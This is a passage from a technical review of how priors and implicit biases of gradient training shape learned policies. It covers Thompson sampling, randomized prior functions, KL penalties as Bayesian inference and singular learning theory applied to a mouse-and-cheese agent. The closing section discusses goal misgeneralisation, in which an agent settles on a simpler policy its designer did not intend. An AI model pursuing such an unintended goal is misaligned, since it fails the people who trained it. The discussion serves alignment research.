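*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, October 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, using three seeds at the best learning rate for each optimiser. Muon's best learning rates were two to four times as high as AdamW's. Qwen3-1.7B, which had collapsed in Fan and colleagues' experiment, rose from 51.2% to 78.2% on MATH-500 with Muon and to 77.8% with AdamW. Using Muon with noisy gradients therefore does not inevitably cause collapse.

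Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on six benchmarks outside the maths training. With either optimiser, the average score changed by less than one percentage point in all four models they trained, and the differences followed the KL divergence from the starting policy. Of the optimiser studies, this one comes closest to comparing equally successful models in new situations. The average could still hide opposite changes on individual tasks.

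## Explicit priors, and when gradient training behaves like them

A starting policy can influence the result of training much as a prior influences a Bayesian posterior, and in a few settings the two effects are mathematically identical.

### Posterior sampling on two gambling machines

An agent with an explicit prior keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and uses it to choose actions. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a simple way to do this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a gambling machine whose arms pay either 1 or 0.

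The agent doesn't know an arm's win probability, so it represents its beliefs about it as a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. Under Beta(1,1), all win probabilities are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each win adds 1 to $a$ and each loss adds 1 to $b$.

Suppose the prior is Beta(1,1) for both arms, and the agent wins 6 of 10 plays on arm A and 1 of 2 on arm B. The posteriors are Beta(7,5) and Beta(2,2), with means of 0.58 and 0.50. The agent then draws one win probability from each posterior and plays the arm with the higher draw. If it draws 0.55 for A and 0.68 for B, it plays B. A win changes B's posterior to Beta(3,2), and a loss changes it to Beta(2,3).

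The draw for B is higher 38% of the time, which is also the posterior probability that B is the better arm. It rises to 54% if the agent plays B and wins, and falls to 23% if it loses. If arm B had a pessimistic prior of Beta(1,9) instead, the same observations would give a posterior of Beta(2,10), and the agent would play B only about 1% of the time.

Thompson sampling explores uncertain arms more often because a wide posterior sometimes produces high draws. In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has won 600 of 1,000 plays on one arm, 400 of 1,000 on a second and 2 of 5 on a third. The second and third arms have similar expected payouts, but Thompson sampling plays the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent would explore both equally often, although the second arm has almost no chance of being the best.

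An agent that always plays the arm with the highest expected payout can get stuck on a worse arm. If it starts with uniform priors and wins its first two plays on an arm that pays 70% of the time, it may never try one that pays 90% of the time, because the expected payout of an untried arm stays at 0.5. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bounds the expected total regret of Thompson sampling with Beta priors. Over $T$ plays of $K$ arms, this regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, so the average regret per play shrinks towards zero as $T$ increases.

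### Random networks as priors

Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for a deep network. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks with different starting weights, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The disagreement between their predictions is the estimate of uncertainty.

But the networks in an ensemble can agree even where data are missing. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent has never received a reward, every network may simply learn to predict zero in all states. The agent then has no reason to visit a state it has never seen. In this sense an ordinary ensemble lacks a prior, because all its uncertainty comes from the observed data.

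Their remedy is to give each network $f_{\theta_k}$ a second, random network $p_k$ that training never changes. The estimate of ensemble member $k$ is the sum

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_{\theta_k}(s,a)+p_k(s,a)$$

Suppose $p_k$ is 0.3 for an action whose value the data show to be zero, and 0.7 for an action in a state the agent has never visited. Training brings $f_{\theta_k}$ to −0.3 for the first action, so $f_{\theta_k} + p_k$ is zero. Even if the network generalizes this −0.3 to the second action, the sum for that action is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and follows its estimates until the episode ends. When it picks member $k$, it heads for the unvisited state, even if getting there takes many steps.

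A network can learn a single number to cancel the constant shift that Sun and colleagues used to create optimism. In states that have no data, a random function is harder to cancel than this shift.

Osband and colleagues tested the method in a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells, where the agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and only an agent that always moves right receives the reward of 1. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn to do this, or about $10^{18}$ for $N=60$. In runs with 20 ensemble members and at most 500,000 episodes, only the version with fixed random networks scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$.

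In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. It was penalised for moving the cart and rewarded only when the pole was balanced near the centre. The ensemble with prior networks learned the task, while DQN, the ordinary ensemble and a strong method for continuous control never achieved a positive return. The prior networks also made a large difference on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, although that comparison used only three seeds.

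The most informative comparison was with an ensemble that used its random starting weights as the prior, with a penalty pulling each network's weights back towards them. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this method and the added prior function both produce exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. In the deep networks, however, the penalty gave little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that such a penalty may have little control over a large network's outputs. They also note that starting weights normally serve as both the prior and the starting point for optimisation, and that a separate prior network may help to separate these roles.

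### A KL penalty as Bayes' rule

The optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning has exactly the form of a Bayesian posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this to explain why the penalty works in language models. For an answer $x$ with reward $r(x)$, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

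To derive the best policy stated at the beginning, write it with a constant $Z$ that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

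The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

In terms of Bayes' rule, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood $p(D\mid h)$, and $Z$ takes the place of $p(D)$. The "evidence" is the assumption that the model's answer is good, as measured by the reward. Suppose the base model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^2\approx7.4$, which raises its probability to 65%.

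Halving $\beta$ squares this factor, which has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. Training longer at a fixed $\beta$ adds no evidence. It only brings the policy closer to the same target. But without a penalty, natural policy gradient starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has an effective $\beta$ of $1/t$ after time $t$, so training longer has the same effect as adding evidence.

Stopping such a run early can therefore have a similar effect to a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty raises the score from an imperfect reward model without improving the true reward.

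Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A badly chosen reward produces the wrong target, and an optimiser may fail to reach even a good target. The prior helps define the target, while implicit biases affect how a real run approximates it. In the three-action example, natural policy gradient without a penalty reaches the policy that the target approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero, but softmax policy gradient does not.

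They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone can reduce a model to a few repetitive outputs, and a method that isn't reinforcement learning achieves comparable results by minimising a different divergence to the same kind of target. They acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities, such as the roughly linear relation between expected reward and the square root of the KL divergence during training.

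### When the reward posterior is not a belief

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that a closely related form of reinforcement learning, which rewards entropy, is exact inference when the environment is deterministic but only approximate inference when it is random.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe reward of 2 and a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1, the reference policy picks each equally often, and $\beta=1$. Weighting each outcome by the exponential of its reward gives a winning ticket a weight of $e^{10}$, so the posterior puts 99.7% of its probability on the lottery, nearly all of it on winning. A KL-penalised agent can change its choice but not the odds of winning. It therefore compares the lottery's expected reward of 1 with the safe reward of 2, and picks the lottery only 27% of the time.

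The posterior also leaves out what the agent doesn't know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a problem in which one action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The agent knows everything except whether the second action gives 2 or −2, which it considers equally likely and could find out by trying the action once.

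Thompson sampling tries the uncertain action in half of all episodes until the action's reward is known. A softmax of expected rewards treats the action like any other with an expected reward of zero. With 100 actions, it picks the uncertain one about once in 270 episodes at a temperature of 1, and about once in 14,700 at a temperature of 0.2. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) likewise argues that inference from exponentiated rewards ignores this kind of uncertainty and can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors.

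This matters less when a language model already produces good answers often enough to learn from them.

### When gradient descent draws from a posterior

In linear regression, gradient descent can produce exact posterior samples even when the objective has no prior term. Lyle gives the conditions for the simplest case. The model has more weights than the data determine, and the data contain no noise. The starting weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian prior in which they are independent and have equal variance. Ordinary gradient descent then runs until the model fits the data perfectly.

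The two-weight example from the beginning, in which $w_1+2w_2=5$, shows why this works. Suppose each starting weight is a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent moves only along the direction $(1,2)$, so it leaves the position along the perpendicular direction $(2,-1)$ unchanged. The final weights are therefore

$$(w_1,w_2)=(1,2)+z\,\frac{(2,-1)}{\sqrt5}$$

where $z$ is the perpendicular part of the starting draw, again with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution. The observation fixes the part of the weights along $(1,2)$ and contains no information about the perpendicular part, which keeps its prior distribution.

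A single run gives one sample. Over many runs, $w_1$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.89, while the prediction $w_1+2w_2$ is always 5. The spread in $w_1$ correctly reflects what the data do not determine. If an optimiser takes equal steps in both weights, as Adam did in the earlier example, the mean of $w_1$ is 5/3 instead of 1, so the runs no longer sample this posterior.

Osband and colleagues describe two changes that the method needs when the data are noisy. Each run adds fresh noise to the targets and penalises the distance from its own draw from the prior. Suppose a weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement of it with noise of variance 1 gives 5. Each run ends halfway between a noisy copy of the measurement and a draw from the prior. The results have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, the same as the Bayesian posterior.

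Lyle also describes an extension to infinitely wide networks, which uses a modified training procedure. Ordinary deep networks trained with SGD have no such guarantee. TD learning is even further from these conditions, because its targets change with its own estimates.

Noise during training is another possible route to a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions, did not vary with the weights, and had the right overall strength. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) applies this idea near a single optimum, where SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving around. With suitable settings, the distribution of weights it visits approximates the posterior there, but this does not determine which optimum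 SGD reaches.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe long SGD runs using singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings behave identically. They find that if SGD settles into a local steady state, the distribution of its weights is a rescaled posterior, corrected for how accessible different regions of weight space are. That correction depends on the training process, so even in this steady state SGD isn't an exact Bayesian sampler.

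### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on deep networks by comparing two probabilities. $P_B(f\mid S)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$, given that it fits the training set $S$. $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)$ is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at $f$. If the two are equal, SGD selects functions with the same probabilities as drawing random networks and discarding those that don't fit $S$.

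In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from 10,000 images. The researchers identified each function by its outputs on 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained the network a million times. Drawing random networks that fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated $P_B$ from a million samples of a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width.

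The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test errors were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Results were similar for other image and text datasets, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for optimisers including Adam. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the way weights map to functions, rather than from SGD.

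Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when typical functions have a probability of around $10^{-30}$, but it still allows the optimiser to favour one of two functions with similar prior probabilities. If random sampling produced two policies equally often, a training method could produce one five times as often as the other and still count as closely agreeing with random sampling.

The optimiser's settings visibly affected the results. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The match also became much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The shared functions still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker preference among the functions that fit, which allows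 other influences to have more effect.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) questioned the general conclusion. They studied "guess and check", which draws random weights until they fit the data and is the same as sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Their model learns a low-rank matrix as a product of several weight matrices. They proved that as the weight matrices get wider, guess and check ends up generalising no better than random weights that ignore the data. For linear models with normalised Gaussian weights, adding layers instead makes its generalisation perfect in the limit. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

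The width result is relevant because Mingard and colleagues used an infinite-width approximation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that this approximation does not directly apply to practical networks. They instead studied finite networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. For their basic network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training images with the average test accuracy after gradient descent.

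| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since one that favoured gradient descent used at most 32 training examples and one that favoured random sampling used many more. It also fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that the two probabilities agreed more closely with larger training sets.

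The trend is less clear in errors than in accuracies. On digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with binary weights also need a special training method, so these numbers may not apply to ordinary networks.

All these experiments used supervised learning with a fixed training set $S$, which an on-policy agent does not have. The test images also resembled the training images, so agreement on them is weak evidence about what happens in a maze with the cheese in a new place.

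### How an implicit bias differs from a prior

Researchers can calculate the consequences of the explicit Beta(1,9) prior before the agent plays, but they have to discover an implicit bias by proving a theorem or training many networks. The random prior functions fall in between, because their designers specify how to draw them but may not know which behaviours the draws favour in a deep network.

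A Bayesian prior over functions also doesn't depend on how a programmer represents them. Suppose the two-weight model uses $u=2w_2$ as its second weight, so the condition becomes $w_1+u=5$. Gradient descent from zero now ends at $w_1=u=2.5$, which means $w_2=1.25$ instead of 2. A Bayesian who converts the prior along with the weight gives $u$ a variance of 4, and the posterior mean stays at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$. The representation also mattered in the three-action example, where doubling the effect of one weight changed which action won under softmax policy gradient. An implicit bias therefore acts on weights and the path they take, and its effect on functions depends on the representation.

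Six wins and four losses update a Beta(1,1) prior to a Beta(7,5) posterior in any order, whereas the primacy bias makes a deep network's result depend on the order of its data. Early results can still change what a Bayesian agent does next, and therefore what data it collects. An ensemble of deep networks may also depend on the order of its data, even if its members have explicit prior functions.

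Bayesian updating also separates what an agent concludes from how it gathered the data. The probability of a history under a hypothesis $h$ is

$$p(D\mid h)=\prod_t \pi_t(a_t\mid \text{history})\;p(r_t\mid a_t,h)$$

The agent's own action probabilities $\pi_t$ are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. A win on arm B therefore adds 1 to the first parameter of B's distribution, no matter how likely the agent was to play B. In the simplest softmax policy gradient, the same win raises B's score by the learning rate times one minus B's probability. At a learning rate of 0.4, the increase is 0.28 if B's probability was 0.3, but only 0.04 if it was 0.9. The Thompson sampler's prior affects which arm it plays, but its posterior is still valid when another agent collected the data.

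Finally, a posterior can be calibrated. If the prior correctly describes the machines an agent will meet, B will be the better arm in 38% of the cases where its posterior probability of being better is 38%. A trained policy's action probabilities need not be calibrated in this way, because softmax policy gradient can lead the policy to choose one of two equally good actions almost every time.

Other random or distributional outputs of a network can also be mistaken for beliefs. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, is a popular way to estimate uncertainty, but Osband and colleagues prove that training on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one. A network that predicts the distribution of returns has a similar limitation. After seeing a coin land 100 heads and 100 tails, it correctly predicts that the two are equally likely, but it would predict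 the same after one head and one tail. A Bayesian would be much more certain that the coin is fair after the 200 tosses than after the two.

Calibration depends on an appropriate prior, and the pessimistic Beta(1,9) could keep an agent away from a good arm for a long time. In supervised tests, *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that random prior functions were crucial for improving an ensemble's joint predictions for several inputs. But those functions came from the same process that generated the test problems, an advantage designers rarely have.

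The mouse and cheese example shows that agreement between networks can be a poor substitute for a posterior. While the cheese is always in the corner, a Bayesian who starts out uncertain whether the goal is the cheese or the corner stays uncertain. But networks trained from different random seeds may all learn to head for the corner. An ensemble of them would then agree on where to go in a new maze, and someone who measured uncertainty by their disagreement would find none.

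## A Bayesian theory of simplicity tested on a trained agent

The reward alone does not explain why networks with different random seeds all learn to head for the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest an explanation based on complexity. They proved that a certain kind of Bayesian learner can prefer simple policies when it has little data, even if these earn less reward, then switch to more complex policies that earn more as it gets more data. They then looked for the same sequence in networks trained on the mouse-and-cheese task with ordinary policy gradient.

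### A posterior over policies

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis. A policy gives probabilities for actions but doesn't predict rewards, so Elliott and colleagues let low regret take the place of good prediction. After $n$ trajectories, which are complete episodes, their generalised posterior over the network's weights $w$ is

$$p(w\mid D_n)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-n\,G_n(w)\big)\,\phi(w)$$

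where $\phi$ is the prior density and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the policy's regret. Suppose two settings of the weights have the same prior density and their estimated regrets differ by 0.1. The better one is then 2.7 times as probable after 10 trajectories and about 22,000 times as probable after 100.

The trajectories come from the policies that the agent followed while it was learning, so their average regret describes those policies and not the candidate $w$. Suppose an episode is a single choice in which "up" has a regret of 0 and "left" has a regret of 1. If the agent picked each half the time, the average regret in the data is 0.5, but a candidate that goes up 90% of the time has a regret of only 0.1. Importance weights correct for this:

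$$G_n(w)=\frac{\rho_1g_1+\rho_2g_2+\dots+\rho_ng_n}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is the regret of the $i$-th trajectory. Its weight $\rho_i$ is the trajectory's probability under the candidate, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In the example, "left" gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and makes up half the data, so the estimate is 0.1, the correct value. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the weight can be computed without them. But the ratios for successive actions multiply. "Up" has a weight of 1.8, and ten such actions in a row would have a weight of 357, so a few long trajectories can dominate the estimate.

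The exponent averages over outcomes, so a jackpot counts only for its expected value, unlike in the earlier lottery example. The resulting posterior still isn't an ordinary belief, because it depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on it as collecting ten times as many trajectories.

### Complexity as volume

A solution's posterior probability depends on its regret and on how many nearby weight settings do almost as well. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) measures the second factor by how fast the volume of these settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra error decreases.

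They compare two error functions of two weights. The function $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has a sharp minimum at the origin, where any change in the weights increases the error. The function $w_1^2w_2^4$ has a degenerate minimum there, because either weight can change without increasing the error while the other stays at zero. The table gives the area of the region where the error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and both weights lie between −1 and 1.

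| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Sharp minimum | Degenerate minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.00031 | 0.76 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.000000031 | 0.080 |

Making the tolerance $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the area by the same factor at the sharp minimum, but only by a factor of about ten at the degenerate one. In general, the volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is 1 for the sharp minimum and 1/4 for the degenerate one. If the error grows quadratically in all $d$ directions around a minimum, $\lambda=d/2$. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC than this, because many changes to their weights leave the output the same.

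A solution with a low LLC is "simple" only relative to how the weights encode it. Suppose a network computes a score as $w^3$. If the best score is 0, the squared error is $w^6$ and the LLC is 1/6. If the best score is 1, the error is roughly quadratic around $w=1$ and the LLC is 1/2. A score of 0 counts as simpler only because the network cubes its weight. The LessWrong discussion of *my criticism of singular learning theory* raises a similar difficulty with a learner whose 15 parameters encode a polynomial. One commenter could not tell, without more work, which of two functions had the lower LLC.

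Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. Doubling the effect of a weight is one such change, but in the earlier three-action problem it changed which action softmax policy gradient selected. The LLC therefore cannot account for every implicit bias of gradient training.

### When the posterior switches

After $n$ trajectories, weights whose regret is within about $1/n$ of a local minimum keep most of their posterior density, and the volume of such weights is proportional to $(1/n)^{\lambda}$. A region around a minimum with regret $G$ therefore has a posterior mass proportional to about $e^{-nG}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this mass is the free energy:

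$$F_n\approx nG+\lambda\ln n$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The statistician Sumio Watanabe derived this formula for ordinary Bayesian learning, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to their generalised posterior.

Suppose a simple policy has regret $G_1$ and LLC $\lambda_1$, and a complex one has lower regret $G_2$ and higher LLC $\lambda_2$. Setting $nG_1+\lambda_1\ln n$ equal to $nG_2+\lambda_2\ln n$ gives the number of trajectories $n^*$ at which the preference switches:

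$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

In the mouse experiment, the estimated LLCs of two successive policies differed by 202.5. If, for illustration, their regrets differed by 0.1, the right-hand side would be 2,025 and $n^*$ would be about 20,000. With a regret difference of 0.01, the switch would come at about 250,000 trajectories.

The prior density is missing from the formula because it only adds a constant to the free energy. Doubling the density around a policy lowers its free energy by 0.69 for any $n$. Lowering the policy's LLC by 1 reduces the free energy by $\ln n$, which is 9.9 at $n=20{,}000$. Matching that reduction would take a 20,000-fold increase in prior density. As data accumulate, how the network encodes a policy therefore matters more than the policy's prior density.

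A constant can still be large in a network with many weights. In Elliott and colleagues' networks, the length of the weight vector ranged from 70 to 77. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1 for each weight, the log densities at these lengths differ by 515, about a quarter of what an LLC difference of 202.5 contributes at $n=20{,}000$.

### Three stages on the way to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese at random on the open 11-by-11 grid in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. They used REINFORCE, with Adam and no baseline, to train networks with 15 convolutional layers. They trained 14 or 15 networks for each of 12 combinations of $\alpha$ (from 0.4 to 0.7) and discount factor (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99). The environment is small enough for them to calculate the regret exactly.

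Most runs kept one policy for a long time and then changed abruptly to a better one. The table shows the typical sequence. The returns are what an ideal version of each policy would earn with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, and the LLC estimates are means over 25 networks trained with these settings. The researchers chose these settings because this combination most often produced all three stages.

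| Policy | Behaviour | Return | LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | Goes up or left with equal probability everywhere | 0.35 | 28.4 (5.7) |
| Corner | Goes to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.49 | 126.2 (47.0) |
| Cheese | Goes straight to the cheese | 0.86 | 328.7 (85.2) |

Each time the policy changed, the regret dropped and the LLC estimate jumped. Chen, Lau and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a small supervised network and called it "opposing staircases" (*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, 2023).

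Some networks skipped a stage and went directly from the up-or-left policy to the cheese policy. All networks did this with a discount factor of 0.99 and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, but only some did with a discount factor of 0.98 and $\alpha=0.7$.

To estimate the LLC, the researchers started from the trained weights, took thousands of noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards the start, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. The three estimates therefore correspond to rises of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.33. The last is nearly as large as the gap between the cheese policy and the corner policy, so the sampling went well beyond nearly optimal weights. The estimates need careful reading because the definition of the LLC concerns very small errors.

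A better policy also has more return to lose, which could exaggerate the upper steps of the staircase. That doesn't account for all of the rise, because the noise also destroyed a larger share of the return, increasing from 8% for the up-or-left policy to 26% and then 38%. The length of the weight vector grew steadily during training, without steps, so the estimates were not just tracking the size of the weights.

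The difference of 202.5 is a rough figure. Lau and colleagues' estimator matched the known LLCs of linear networks with up to 100 million weights, but the true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. *From Global to Local* (2025) adds that theory does not yet explain why this kind of sampling recovers local information.

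In every run, the LLC estimate fell gradually late in training, while the mouse's policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler encodings of the same policy. Lau and colleagues had found a related effect in image classifiers, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs, even among networks that fitted the training data perfectly. At equal regret, the free-energy formula favours the lower LLC for any amount of data, so the late fall is in the direction the theory predicts. But a learner that sampled from the posterior would not be expected to reach the more complex encoding first.

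### Whether training follows the posterior

The theorem requires that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the grid, where moves are deterministic, but not in a lottery, where a winning ticket pays more than its expected value. The policy must also be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The network in the experiment breaks this condition because its ReLU units and max-pooling have kinks.

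The formula also relies on the early policies being local minima of the regret, and on an extra condition on the variance there that has to be checked case by case. Gradient descent with small steps cannot leave a true local minimum. The networks did leave their plateaus, so the plateaus may have been saddle points or gentle slopes, or noise in the gradient may have pushed the networks out.

Even if all these conditions held, the theorem would describe the posterior, not SGD. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between the two an open problem and test only qualitative predictions. Putting numbers into the formula supports their caution. The returns in the table give a regret gap of 0.37 between the corner policy and the cheese policy, so the posterior should switch after about 4,600 trajectories, or about half of the first batch of 9,600 parallel environments. With the assumed gap of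 0.1, it should switch after about two batches. The network they use as their main example was still following the corner policy after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million trajectories.

The order of the stages is also a problem. By the same calculation, the posterior would give more weight to the corner policy than to the up-or-left policy only after about 6,100 trajectories, when it would already give more weight to the cheese policy than to either. The corner policy should therefore never have the most weight, yet the researchers picked these settings because networks so often stopped at that policy. A statistical test in the paper gives similar evidence, since the LLC estimate rose more per unit of return gained in the first change of policy than in the second. Including the smaller terms that the formula omits, or correcting errors in the estimates, could restore the expected order. If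 neither does, the long corner stage reflects something about gradient training that the posterior doesn't capture.

The timing also depends on $\alpha$ in the wrong direction. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 widens the regret gap between the up-or-left and corner policies from 0.12 to 0.14, which should make the switch happen earlier. But according to an equation that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, it happens later, at 988 updates instead of 850. A higher discount factor also delayed the switch. The formula predicts a delay for most of these settings, but a much smaller one.

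In the supervised case, Chen and colleagues compared the posterior with SGD directly. Their network compressed six inputs into two hidden units, and its solutions form regular polygons when drawn in a plane. The theory predicted that the posterior would move from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior did so between 600 and 700. They never saw SGD make that move. They therefore propose only that each abrupt change in SGD has a counterpart in the posterior, which leaves open when SGD makes the change and whether it makes every change that the posterior makes. Nobody has yet sampled from the posterior for the mouse.

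Changing the units of reward is an easy way to test the theory. If every reward were ten times as large, the posterior would switch after about a tenth as many trajectories. In training, however, Adam's division cancels the factor of ten almost exactly, so the stages should occur at the same updates as before.

*my impression of singular learning theory*, another LessWrong post, questions the mechanism. Its author can see why SGD would be drawn to broad basins, but not to the degenerate points that matter in this theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker partly answer this with their result that degenerate regions strongly affect where SGD goes late in training. But their result concerns a steady state after a long run, and the mouse's stages occur before training reaches that state.

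### Other explanations for the stages

With $\alpha=0.6$, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes and in any other given cell in about 0.5%. The corner policy is simpler than the cheese policy, but it also solves the situation that the network meets most often. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered models, describes a linear network trained by gradient descent that learns frequent skills first, with plateaus in between, and these stages can be explained without a posterior. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, suggests that an apparent bias towards simplicity in supervised learning might really be a bias towards frequent patterns.

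Stages can also come from the shape of the error landscape. Networks that start with small weights often move from one saddle point to the next, computing a more complex function each time. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved this for some linear and two-layer networks, but not for the whole training of deeper ones. This account predicts both the plateaus and the rising complexity, so the opposing staircases do not favour the Bayesian theory over it.

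Another explanation is specific to reinforcement learning. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent's control over its own data can make it learn one thing at a time, even when learning several in parallel would be better. A mouse that only goes up and left gets no reward on levels where the cheese is below it or to its right. In the idealised posterior, importance weights correct for the choice of data, at least on average, but in a real run the first rewards for going down or right have to come from rare exploratory moves.

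An experiment could separate the effects of frequency and complexity by moving the favoured cell from the corner to the middle of the grid. The cheese would be there just as often, but the mouse would have to use all four moves and keep track of its own position. If frequency causes the intermediate stage, networks should still learn to go to the favoured cell first. If complexity causes it, the stage should have a higher LLC and become shorter or disappear.

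### Simpler policies and alignment

Elliott and colleagues draw conclusions for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. People usually think of an imperfect policy as an unfinished version of the best one. On their view, it may be a different kind of solution that wins because it is simpler. The posterior prefers a simple policy to one with lower regret as long as

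$$\delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\delta G$$

If the better policy is also the safe one, limited training could therefore end at a simpler, misaligned policy. The paper describes goal misgeneralisation as arguably an example of this. If training had stopped after 2,000 updates in its main example, the mouse would have gone to the corner, although the designer wanted it to find the cheese.

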